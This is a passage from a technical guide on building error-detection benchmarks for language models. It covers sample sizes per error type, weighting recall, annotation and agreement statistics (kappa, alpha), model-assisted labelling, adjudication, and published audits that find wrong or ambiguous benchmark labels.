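| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 7 points |

With 25 errors in each category, a detector that finds 60% of one kind and 40% of the other may be equally good at both. Halving the margin of error in a detection rate requires four times as many errors. GPT-4's responses in ReaLMistake contain 31 to 36 reasoning errors per task, which gives a margin of about 17 percentage points, even before allowing for responses with more than one kind of error.

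A natural sample rarely contains enough errors of an uncommon kind. If one response in 100 contains an omission, annotators would have to label about 10,000 responses to find 100 omissions. Most benchmark builders will have to measure fewer categories or add elicited and inserted errors to the rare ones.

### Equal weights or natural frequencies

Once a builder has added enough examples of rare errors, the benchmark's mix of errors no longer matches ordinary use. The overall score then depends on how the builder combines recall across categories. An equal average gives every category the same weight, while a frequency-weighted average weights each category by its share of the errors in ordinary use.

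These can differ widely, as they do for the detector that missed most contradictions. The shares below combine question answering and summarization and come from the character counts in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*.

| Type of error | Share of erroneous text | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | 0.7% | 18.3% |
| Evident baseless information | 69.5% | 75.8% |
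| Subtle baseless information | 13.3% | 82.9% |
| Equal average | | 48% |
| Frequency-weighted average | | 66% |

A detector that found 55% of every type would win on the equal average but lose on the weighted one. The weighted average better predicts how much erroneous text a detector will catch, if the shares of each error type match those in the intended use. The equal average is better at showing which types a detector misses, but it can be unstable. Here, subtle conflicts make up less than 1% of the erroneous text but determine a quarter of the equal average. Neither average accounts for harm, so a wrong drug dose counts no more than a wrong place name.

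Weighting error types by frequency requires data on how common each type is, which a benchmark builder may not have. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories and pointed out that nobody knows how common each type is in real papers, so the types that systems miss could be the most common ones.

Litvak considers estimating the shares from the detectors' own findings. If systems catch only 10% of a planted type, one could assume that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the systems report. As Litvak acknowledges, this doesn't work for types that no system catches. The estimate would also be very imprecise when few errors are planted. If the 10% came from finding 2 of 20 planted errors, the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere from 1% to 32%, and the multiplier from about 3 to 80. False alarms would also inflate the estimate.

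It is safer to take the weights from the random natural sample that supplies the benchmark's main result, if annotators record the kind of every error in it. Publishing each category's recall and number of errors lets users apply their own weights, which would probably differ between a hospital and a newspaper.

A response without errors has no error type, so the false-positive rate has to be broken down differently. The builder can break it down by task, or have detectors label the type of each error they report.

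## Labelling responses and measuring agreement

Two careful people can give the same response different labels, either because one of them overlooked a mistake or because the rules leave room for both labels. A labelling procedure should correct the oversights and expose the gaps in the rules before they affect anyone's score. It usually has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as an error, including borderline cases.
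2. Train the annotators on practice responses.
3. Run a pilot, measure how often annotators agree, and revise the rules.
4. Have two people label each response, or a random sample, without seeing each other's labels.
5. Settle the disagreements (adjudication).
6. Keep a record of every question, response and label dropped along the way, with the reason.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) took most of these steps in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* and reported where they fell short, so their benchmark is a good worked example. It is a set of physics solutions for testing whether language models can find mistakes in another model's step-by-step reasoning.

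### Checking the questions first

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects.

| Stage of selection | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Physics, including fields such as biophysics | 228 |
| Text only, because some detectors cannot read images | 178 |
| One exact answer, to make lucky guesses less likely | 144 |
| Several steps of physical reasoning needed, not just recall | 99 |
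| After setting aside nine questions for a pilot | 90 |
| After dropping flawed questions discovered during labelling | 79 |

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the 79 questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions.

An answer key is also a set of labels, and it can contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions and judged that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They kept 79 questions and corrected the answers to 14 of them. Without those corrections, annotators would have judged nearly one in five solutions against a faulty answer.

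Yeadon and colleagues also dropped questions that had no single right answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model's answer could differ from the official one without containing a mistake.

### Defining an error and its borderline cases

Each solution received one label for whether its final answer is correct and another for the first step that contains an error, if there is one. The rules define this step as the earliest one that states something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They also settle several borderline cases.

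| Case | Label |
|---|---|
| The solution tries an approach, finds it unsuitable and abandons it | No error |
| It makes a false claim while trying that approach | Error |
| It makes a false claim and corrects it later | Error, at the step with the false claim |
| It omits a derivation but asserts nothing false | No error |
| It adds a false remark that doesn't affect the answer | Error |
| Step 2 gives a height as 2R instead of R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the answer | Error, at step 2 |

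The last case shows why the rules require annotators to mark the first false step rather than the most damaging one. Annotators can find the first false step by reading in order and stopping when they reach it. If they had to find the most damaging step, they would need to work out how each mistake affected everything after it, and they would often disagree.

Benchmarks differ on what counts as an error. Hard2Verify treats a missing justification as an error, but Yeadon and colleagues don't, so the same solution could be faulty in one benchmark and sound in the other. Neither rule is more correct, but a detector needs to be given the one that applies, so Yeadon and colleagues included their rules in every detector's prompt.

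### Training annotators and running a pilot

For ReaLMistake, Kamoi and colleagues trained 14 faculty members and graduate students on five difficult practice responses for each of the three tasks, checking every practice label by hand and giving detailed feedback. Annotators who made major mistakes received five more responses, and training continued until everyone understood the instructions, which took about two weeks.

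Practice of this kind shows whether the annotators understand the rules, and a pilot can also show whether the rules work. For their pilot, Yeadon and colleagues used the 27 solutions to the nine questions they had set aside. The lead author labelled nine of these as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then labelled the other 18 separately.

The annotators initially filled in two further fields, on how coherent the reasoning was and what type of error it contained. The most common coherence rating accounted for 92.2% of the judgements, and two of the error types accounted for 74.5% of the type labels. Neither field proved useful, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped both. They also found that annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and gives it up. The rules for labelling such reasoning come from the pilot.

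The coherence field also shows how misleading simple agreement can be. If two annotators each gave the most common rating to 92.2% of solutions at random, without reading them, they would still agree on at least 85% of solutions.

### Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. *Cohen's kappa* corrects it for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

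κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the raw agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if both annotators labelled at random but kept their usual rates. If one annotator answers "error" for a share *a* of the items and the other for a share *b*, then *pₑ* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The correction makes a large difference in a check that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, carried out on their error labels. AlphaDiana is a system for measuring how well AI agents solve problems. Two people separately read the records of 42 failed attempts and decided whether each of 17 types of error was present, which makes 714 decisions. They agreed on 86.8% of them, but kappa was only 0.472. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives:

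*pₑ* = (0.868 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472) = 0.75

Two people labelling at random would therefore have agreed about 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues don't publish the underlying counts, but their figures fit this reconstruction:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Both annotators found the error type | 57 |
| Only one annotator found it | 94 |
| Neither annotator found it | 563 |

Most of the agreement comes from cases where neither annotator found an error. At least one annotator found an error type in 151 cases, and both did in only 57 of those (38%). If each annotator had found an error in half of all cases, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.74.

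Kappa therefore depends on how common errors are as well as on the annotators' skill. Suppose two annotators each correctly label 90% of the responses that contain an error and 90% of those that don't, and make their mistakes independently.

| | Half of responses contain an error | One in ten contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.39 |
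| Share of one annotator's "error" labels that are right | 90% | 50% |

In the second set, half of the "error" labels from a single annotator would be wrong. The low kappa reflects this problem, which can't be seen from raw agreement, but it isn't enough to conclude that the second set had worse annotators. A builder can avoid the problem of choosing one statistic by publishing the counts, so that readers can calculate any statistic themselves.

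Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have labelled the same items. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with graded scales:

α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the disagreement observed within items, and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the labels among the items. For yes-or-no labels, *Dₑ* is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. In the AlphaDiana reconstruction, *Dₒ* is 94/714, or 0.132, and *Dₑ* is 0.249, so alpha is 0.47, almost the same as kappa. On a graded scale, alpha can give more weight to a four-point difference than to a one-point difference.

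As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, use 0.667 as the threshold for tentative agreement. Agreement can fall below this threshold even on questions that sound factual. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recorded what research papers on language processing report about their annotators, such as how many there were and whether they were paid. Researchers in the field did the recording after running a pilot and discussing the categories at length, but alpha between them was only 0.585.

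### Verifying a label or labelling blind

None of these statistics is available for ReaLMistake's reference labels, because the second annotator only verified the first one's label.

A verifier who can see the label may also miss more errors. In an invented example, 100 responses each contain an error and the first annotator finds 80 of them.

| | Second annotator labels blind | Second annotator verifies a visible label |
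|---|---|---|
| What the second annotator does | Finds 80% of all errors, independently of the first | Reads the 20 responses wrongly labelled "no error" less suspiciously and finds 8 of the errors |
| Disagreements about faulty responses | 32 | 8 |
| Errors still missed after adjudication | 4 | 12 |

How much a visible label reduces a verifier's attention will vary with the person and the task. But verifying an existing label is faster than a second blind reading, and it is often good enough when the label is "error" and comes with an explanation. For example, a verifier can check the claim that the Grieg crater is on Mercury without reading the rest of the response. A "no error" label gives the verifier nothing specific to check, so responses with that label most need a second, blind reading. They should be mixed with some responses labelled "error", because a second annotator who knows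 that every response was labelled "no error" is no longer blind.

A builder who can't get two labels for every response can collect a second label for a random sample. At six minutes per response, 200 second labels take 20 hours. If the two annotators agree on 87% of the sampled responses, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

OpenAI's study of code reviews suggests why people agree more easily once somebody has pointed out an error. McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare critiques of the same code. On low-rated code from ChatGPT's ordinary training data, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Their agreement was significantly higher on code with an inserted bug, where they also saw a description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues think the description gave contractors something concrete to judge by. The greater average severity of the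 inserted bugs may also have contributed.

Showing annotators descriptions of proposed errors can raise agreement without improving the labels. If a description mistakenly calls a harmless line of code a bug, annotators who read it may well all agree that the line is a bug. It is safer for annotators to label blind and see the proposed errors only afterwards, when they settle disagreements. Agreement can then be measured from the blind labels, and the adjudicator still has a specific claim to check.

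### What ReaLMistake's human score measures

Kamoi and colleagues take the experts' average F1 of 95.7 as evidence that people can label the responses with high agreement. But F1 here compares an expert's labels with the reference labels, not with another expert's labels.

The mathematics task shows the difference. On GPT-4's responses, the experts had a recall of 81.8% and a precision of 100%, which give an F1 of 90.0. Kamoi and colleagues don't report the counts behind these figures, but the following reconstruction for 35 responses fits them.

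| | Expert: error | Expert: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: error | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Reference label: no error | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 35 |

On these counts, the expert labels match the reference labels for 31 of 35 responses, and kappa is about 0.77. The published accuracy of 88.2% fits a sample of 34 responses slightly better, which would make kappa 0.76. Because the sample contains only 22 errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 61% to 93%.

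Suppose that a second expert also finds 18 of the 22 errors and raises no false alarms. If both experts miss the same four errors, they agree on every response and their kappa is 1. If they miss entirely different errors, they disagree on eight responses, which lowers their raw agreement to 77% and their kappa to 0.54. Each expert has an F1 of 90.0 against the reference labels in both cases, so F1 doesn't determine how well the experts agree with each other.

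An expert's score against the reference labels measures how well a person can do the detector's job, so it is a suitable standard for comparing detectors with people. It cannot show whether the reference labels are right, because every disagreement counts as the expert's error, even when the label is wrong.

### Why detailed labels get less agreement

Adding an error's location and type to a label would make it more informative, but people agree less about these details. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairwise agreement fell steadily as the question became more specific.

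| Question about the solution | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Where is the first error, to within one step? | 0.643 |
| Which step exactly contains the first error? | 0.434 |

Some of this drop is inevitable, because two people are less likely to agree by chance when choosing among a dozen steps than when answering a yes-or-no question. But Yeadon and colleagues also found that two neighbouring steps could often both be defended as the first error. For instance, a solution might introduce a doubtful assumption in one step and write the resulting false equation in the next.

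Studies of translation show that agreement between annotators can be low. Almaghout and colleagues used human annotations of errors in translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. People annotated each passage in three independent rounds, so each round can be used as a reference for evaluating the others.

| What two rounds of annotation had to agree on | F1 |
|---|---|
| The location of an error, with any overlap | 0.51 |
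| The exact characters marked | 0.43 |
| The location of an error, and that it is major | 0.45 |
| The location of an error, and that it is minor | 0.33 |
| The location of an error, and that it is a mistranslation | 0.37 |
| The location of an error, and that it concerns grammar | 0.18 |
| That the whole passage contains no error | 0.10 |

The 0.51 is low even though a single shared character counted as an overlap. Translation quality is partly subjective, so a task designed for objective labels should produce higher agreement.

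The simplest label, which marks a passage as error-free, has the lowest score. Passages were often several paragraphs long, and annotators disagreed about whether a slight imperfection counted as a minor error. One such disagreement is enough to change the whole passage's label. Error-free passages may also have been rare, which tends to lower F1. Still, a yes-or-no label isn't automatically objective. The rules need to state how serious a flaw must be before it counts, especially for long responses.

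Detailed labels are worth collecting even if the benchmark won't score them. Annotators who have to name the faulty step must find a definite mistake rather than report a vague suspicion. Adjudicators can then see what the annotators disagree about. The builder can score detectors mainly on the binary label and publish the error locations separately, with their own agreement figures. If two steps are equally defensible, the reference can list both.

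### Using language models to label

Yeadon and colleagues labelled the main set in two separate ways, which they call arms. In the human arm, physicists returned 204 annotations covering 198 solutions. The researchers later excluded some of these, leaving human labels for 174 of the 237 solutions. At most six solutions had a second human label, so agreement between physicists on the main set is practically unknown.

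In the other arm, language models labelled all 237 solutions in five rounds:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the solution.
2. GPT-5.5 argued against that label.
3. Claude replied.
4. GPT-5.5 labelled the solution independently.
5. Claude read everything and gave a final verdict.

Among the solutions that both arms labelled, they agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% and on whether the reasoning contained an error for 79.3%. The 79.3% corresponds to a kappa of very roughly 0.5 to 0.6, depending on how often each arm reported an error. When both arms named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The 51.4% probably comes from 19 matches in 37 solutions, in which case the 95% interval is about 36% to 67%.

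Yeadon and colleagues didn't have the resources for physicists to label every solution, so the models mainly helped by labelling the remaining 63. They also provided a second opinion on the others. A model that proposes a specific error can save a person time, because checking the proposal takes less work than searching the whole solution.

But two models may agree because they make the same mistake. GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions, so it was partly judging its own work, and Claude Opus 4.8 was judging solutions by its predecessor. A flaw that led a model to write a false step could also lead it to approve that step. The debate doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because neither debater will object to a claim that both accept.

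Labels that come partly from a model can also favour that model, and possibly others in its family, when those models are later tested as detectors. Yeadon and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for this reason. They were less strict during adjudication, when they consulted newer models from both families. They also accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed solutions and later tested it as a detector. They report that excluding Fable 5 doesn't change their central results.

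A model can agree well with human annotators on average and still be an unreliable annotator. In the AlphaDiana check, a model's labels agreed with the two human annotators 88.0% of the time on average, slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other. But the model agreed with one annotator 91.5% of the time and with the other only 84.5%. Its labels may reflect the first annotator's reading of the rules, and we can't tell from these figures whether that reading was the better one.

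Model suggestions can also change what people mark. In an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues (2025), summarized by Almaghout and colleagues, translation annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with AI assistance and 0.5 without it. They were also more consistent with one another when they had assistance. Some of the additional errors were probably real ones that people would have overlooked, but others may be doubtful suggestions that several annotators accepted. A builder can find out how many belong to each group only by checking the added errors separately.

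### Relying on one adjudicator

The lead author combined the two arms' labels and settled disagreements without seeing which arm had proposed which label, so a preference for people or for models couldn't easily influence the decision. The author set the labels for 42 of the 237 solutions this way.

Those decisions are concentrated in the most interesting part of the set.

| Final labels | Solutions |
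|---|---|
| Correct answer, no error in the reasoning | 130 |
| Wrong answer | 83 |
| Correct answer, error in the reasoning | 24 |

Yeadon and colleagues care most about the 24 solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning, because a detector can't find the error by looking at the answer. In the experiment, detectors that received the correct answer got no better at flagging these solutions. The author set the label for 16 of the 24 (two thirds), compared with 26 of the other 213 (about an eighth), so the labels in the most important group depend more on one person's judgement.

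Which solutions belong in the group also depends heavily on the definition of an error. In eight of the 24 solutions, the error occurred during exploration or the model repaired it before reaching its conclusion. Seven had a false supplementary claim, and seven had a slip in the calculation or algebra that didn't affect the requested answer. Only two had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. In one of those, the question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down with a mute on the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about an amplitude.

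If the rules had counted only errors that undermine the conclusion, 22 of the 24 solutions would have been labelled sound. The labels for the eight repaired or exploratory errors depend especially on the rules, because pilot annotators had disagreed most about errors of these kinds. The written definition makes these labels consistent, but users may reasonably care less about an error that the model itself corrected.

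The labelling process had access to the correct answer, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this may make subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reach it. The true number of solutions that contain an error but reach the correct answer could therefore be higher than 24. A builder could test this by having someone label a sample of the solutions without seeing the answer.

A second adjudicator would also have helped, even for a small part of the set. Another physicist could have decided the 16 most important cases without seeing the first decisions. If the two had disagreed on five, readers would know that these labels are fragile. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a more demanding arrangement, in which two people labelled each item separately and tried to reach a consensus, and a third decided the cases they couldn't resolve. They estimate the staff cost at about €6,300 for 72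 annotation tasks described in 41 papers, or nearly €90 per task.

### Keeping a record of what was dropped

Dropping disputed cases is often sensible, since no adjudicator can make an ambiguous item objective. But it also raises the agreement figures. If two annotators disagree about 10 of 100 responses and the builder removes those 10, agreement rises from 90% to 100% even though no labels were corrected. Detectors may score better too, because the removed responses were probably among the hardest.

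Kunilovskaya and colleagues began with 61 papers and kept 41. They removed papers if a third annotator couldn't settle the number of annotation tasks, and complex papers that seemed to contain more than three. Their labels and agreement figure therefore cover the more straightforward two thirds of the sample.

Researchers can easily check the effect of dropping cases if they keep the labels. Zhou and colleagues removed 18 of their 60 attempts, including nine for which they couldn't establish whether the attempt had failed. When they put those nine back, agreement between the two annotators fell only from 86.8% to 86.2%, so excluding them had not inflated agreement much.

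Many papers don't give readers enough information to make such a check. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported how researchers recruited annotators and how much material the annotators labelled, but often omitted training, adjudication and agreement values, especially when the annotation was for evaluating a model.

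A builder can store each dropped response with its original labels, the stage at which it was removed and the reason. If the licence allows, the builder can release these responses in a separate file alongside the benchmark. Other researchers could then test detectors on the cases that people found hardest to judge.

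## Finding wrong and ambiguous labels

Some labels in a finished benchmark are wrong, and some items have no single right label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports both kinds of item in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one problem, two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days. The answer key gives the total as 150, but the correct total is 2 × 4 × 30 = 240.

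Another problem concerns a carriage hired for four hours, one of them free. The first paid hour costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The key gives $75, which is correct if the second and third paid hours each cost twice as much as the first (15 + 30 + 30). If the price doubles every hour, the total is $105 (15 + 30 + 60). Both readings are defensible, so changing the key to $105 would not remove the ambiguity.

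A builder can correct a wrong label as soon as someone notices it, but fixing an ambiguous item requires rewording it or adding a rule after the response model has already answered the old version.

### An audit of 14 fact-checking datasets

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for both problems in 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. To avoid reading every item, they used language models to choose which ones people should inspect:

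1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) labelled every item and gave reasons. On about 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the dataset's label.
2. Three judges, all running on GPT-4o-mini, checked the reasons. One asked whether they covered the whole statement, another whether they led to the verdict, and another whether each step was justified. Seo and colleagues kept an item only if all three judges approved, which left 344.
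3. Two of the researchers read each remaining item along with the model's reasoning. They recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable.

| What both readers concluded | Classification | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct, nothing debatable | Wrong label | 117 | 6.7% |
| Reasoning incorrect, nothing debatable | Model error | 68 | 3.9% |
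| Anything else | Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |

The model errors were often small oversights. In one case, GPT-4o accepted a statement that a racing manager was his father's youngest son, although the document did not give the birth order.

Screening reduced the number of items to inspect from 1,749 to 344. At about four minutes per reading, this cuts the combined time for two readers from about 233 hours to 46. Four fifths of the inspected items had a wrong label or were ambiguous.

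The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items. Seo and colleagues rechecked the disagreements to remove simple slips, but the "ambiguous" group may still include hard items that have a right answer but one reader misjudged.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by the main reason for doubt. Four items (2.5%) fitted none of their categories.

| Kind | Share | In the document | In the statement | Source of doubt |
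|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | A fashion photographer named only as Richardson | Terry Richardson | The document never gives the first name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company says of its tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologizes | The remark may or may not be an apology |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | A phonetic symbol in a table of consonants | The language has the Spanish ñ | The reader must know that the symbol stands for that sound |
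| Numerical | 10.1% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds | Around 198 pounds | The figures differ slightly |

Some of these items are ambiguous only because a rule is missing. A rule allowing rounded figures would settle the weight example, though most people would probably call that statement supported even without one. A rule about outside knowledge would settle the consonant example. The tweet example is harder because someone would have to define an apology, and the definition would leave its own borderline cases.

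Seo and colleagues were working with finished datasets whose rules differed, so they set the items aside instead of adding rules.

### How the scores and ranks changed

They put the 159 ambiguous items in a set called GRAYFACTS and the other 1,590, with 117 labels corrected, in one called CLEARFACTS. They then compared nine detectors on the data before and after this cleaning, leaving out the four models that had helped find the problems. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for "supported" and the F1 for "not supported". The table shows the top six.

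| Detector | Before cleaning | Rank | After cleaning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth. With this many items, the margin of error on a score near 82 is about two points, so the detectors ranked third to sixth are practically tied. MiniCheck's fall behind OpenAI's o1 is more convincing, because it went from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind.

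On the ambiguous items, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 against the original labels, far below what random guessing would have scored. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. The way the items were selected probably explains these low scores. An item could enter GRAYFACTS only if a strong model had already disagreed with its label, and o1 tends to agree with other strong models. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently, which may contribute but is unlikely on its own to push a score so far below random guessing. Because of the selection, these scores are a poor measure of how well a detector handles ambiguity.

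### What the audit could have missed

Nobody inspected the roughly 1,400 items that failed the judges' screening or that all four models labelled the same way as the dataset. If a model and the original annotator overlooked the same false detail, the wrong label remained. Seo and colleagues say preliminary experiments suggested few such cases, but they give no figure.

The corrections also favour detectors that resemble the four models, because every corrected label matches the verdict of at least one of them. Leaving those four out of the ranking reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose 100 labels are wrong and the panel of models identifies 60 of them. One detector always gives the panel's verdict. Another also gets 60 of these labels right, but its mistakes are unrelated to the panel's.

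| On the 100 items with wrong labels | Detector like the panel | Unrelated detector |
|---|---|---|
| True verdicts | 60 | 60 |
| Matches with the original labels | 40 | 40 |
| Matches after 60 corrections | 100 | 52 |

The detectors are equally good and had the same score before the corrections, but the one that matches the panel now leads by 48 items, or 4.8 points in a benchmark of 1,000. It is now marked correct on the 60 corrected items, and it is still marked correct on the 40 items where it makes the same mistake as the remaining wrong labels. Real detectors resemble each other less closely than this, but some of MiniCheck's fall could have the same cause, because it was the only detector in the comparison trained specifically for the task.

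A builder can estimate how many of the 1,400 undisputed items have wrong labels by having people label a random sample of them without seeing any verdict. If a sample of 200 contains no wrong labels, the true share is probably below 1.5%, or about 21 items. If it contains ten, the models have missed far too many wrong labels.

The rates of 6.7% and 9.1% also come from a set that Seo and colleagues had already filtered. Before the audit, they used Llama 3.1 405B to screen each statement without its document, and discarded about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One discarded statement, "Employees have 52 days to accept," is unclear alone, but the document might make clear which employees and which offer it refers to. Because of this filtering, Seo and colleagues warn against applying their rates to the original datasets.

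### Labels that stronger models reject

Land and Bikel needed no model to argue against a label. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version, the probability that model *m* gives the answer in the key to item *i* is:

*P* = *cᵢ* + (*dᵢ* − *cᵢ*) × σ(*aᵢ*(*θₘ* − *bᵢ*))

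Here *θₘ* is the model's ability and *bᵢ* is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty, and *aᵢ* determines how steeply it rises. A very weak model gives the keyed answer with probability *cᵢ*, for example by guessing, and an extremely strong model gives it with probability *dᵢ*.

Stronger models should match a correct answer key more often, even on a hard item. On a two-choice item, weak, average and strong models might match a correct key 50%, 60% and 95% of the time, and a wrong key 50%, 30% and 5% of the time. Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from items that fitted the general ranking of models. For each item, they then fitted the curve once assuming the key was right (*dᵢ* = 1) and once assuming it was wrong (*dᵢ* = 0), and flagged the item if the second curve fitted the answers better.

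The method was applied to seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models, and flagged 874 of 19,164 items. These benchmarks contain multiple-choice questions and pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, not error labels. GPT-5.4, serving as referee, judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those that GPT-5.4 didn't consider subjective were mislabelled.

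Many of the bad labels came from mechanical rules. One part of RM-Bench, a set of response pairs, matches a terse response with a detailed one into which the builders had tried to insert a mistake. The terse response is labeled as better, but it was sometimes too short to be useful. For example, when a user asked how to make escargot, the response labeled as better was a one-sentence summary and the other was a full recipe. The method flagged 32% of the items in that part.

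It can also flag correct labels. On a difficult question with a tempting wrong answer, weak models may guess while strong models all choose the wrong answer, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong key. Land and Bikel treat the flagged items as a list for people to review.

This could be a particular problem for error-detection benchmarks because detectors differ in how readily they report errors. If 63% of the responses contain an error, a detector that flags every response matches 63% of the labels and may look more able than a cautious one. It also contradicts every "no error" label, so the method might mark those labels as suspicious. Before relying on the marked labels, a builder should check that the detectors with high estimated ability also have low false-positive rates.

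Few builders will have results from 114 detectors. When Land and Bikel reduced the panel to 29 models, 90% of the top 100 flagged items were mislabelled. With seven models, the figure fell to 71%, slightly below the 75% they got by counting how many models rejected each label. A builder with only a handful of detectors can therefore count rejections instead of fitting curves.

Flagged items are also useful for checking models, since unusually high agreement with wrong labels is a good reason to investigate how a model was trained. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on response pairs, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it to public benchmarks. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

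### People deciding between models and old labels

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had people settle each dispute. They used two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600), whose labels record whether a summary contains anything inconsistent with its article. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash searched each summary for unsupported text, quoted the first instance they found and explained the problem.

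Whenever the two models and the old label did not all agree, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They saw the old label and both models' explanations, but not each other's decisions. Each used their own idea of what counts as a hallucination. They agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, then discussed the rest.

The adjudicators reviewed 41 QAGS-C summaries and changed 22 labels, or 9% of the whole set. Sixteen of the changes were from "consistent" to "hallucinated". In 21 cases, both models' labels differed from the old one, and the adjudicators chose the models' label in 15 of them. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. For SummEval, the adjudicators changed 78 labels among the first 100 of 242 disputed cases. Atasoy and colleagues also report accuracy gains for SummEval, but those gains don't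 follow from these counts, so the QAGS-C results are a better guide.

If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote among the old label, the two models and the two adjudicators decided the final label. If both models' labels are "hallucinated", the old label is "consistent" and the adjudicators are split, the models' label wins by three votes to two. The same two models are then scored against the resulting labels, whereas Seo and colleagues excluded their panel from the ranking.

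| Audit | What prompts a review | Who decides | What they see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | A model disputes the label and three judges accept its reasons | Two researchers per item | The model's reasoning | 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous items among 344 |
| Land and Bikel | Stronger models match the label less often | GPT-5.4, with researchers checking the most suspicious items | For GPT-5.4, the label and arguments on both sides | 81% of 874 mislabelled or subjective |
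| Atasoy and colleagues | Either of two models disputes the label | Two researchers | The old label and both models' explanations | 22 of 41 labels changed in QAGS-C |

In the audits of Seo and Atasoy, the adjudicators knew where each verdict came from. GPT-5.4 was told which answer was the benchmark's, and Land and Bikel don't describe any blinding for their own checks. The lack of blinding matters most when only one side gives reasons. In the QAGS-C audit, the models gave a quotation and an explanation, while the old label came with neither. Atasoy and colleagues plausibly conclude that models notice inconsistencies that annotators overlook, but they also acknowledge that the explanations can influence adjudicators.

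A builder could test whether persuasive arguments lead adjudicators to reject correct labels. For each disputed item, a model writes the best case for each label, and the adjudicator reads the two cases in random order without knowing which label is the original. The builder mixes in some items with well-established labels. If adjudicators reject 10% of those labels, persuasive arguments probably account for some of the other changes too.

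### What random label errors do to scores

Suppose a share *e* of binary labels is wrong, at random. A detector with true accuracy *a* matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

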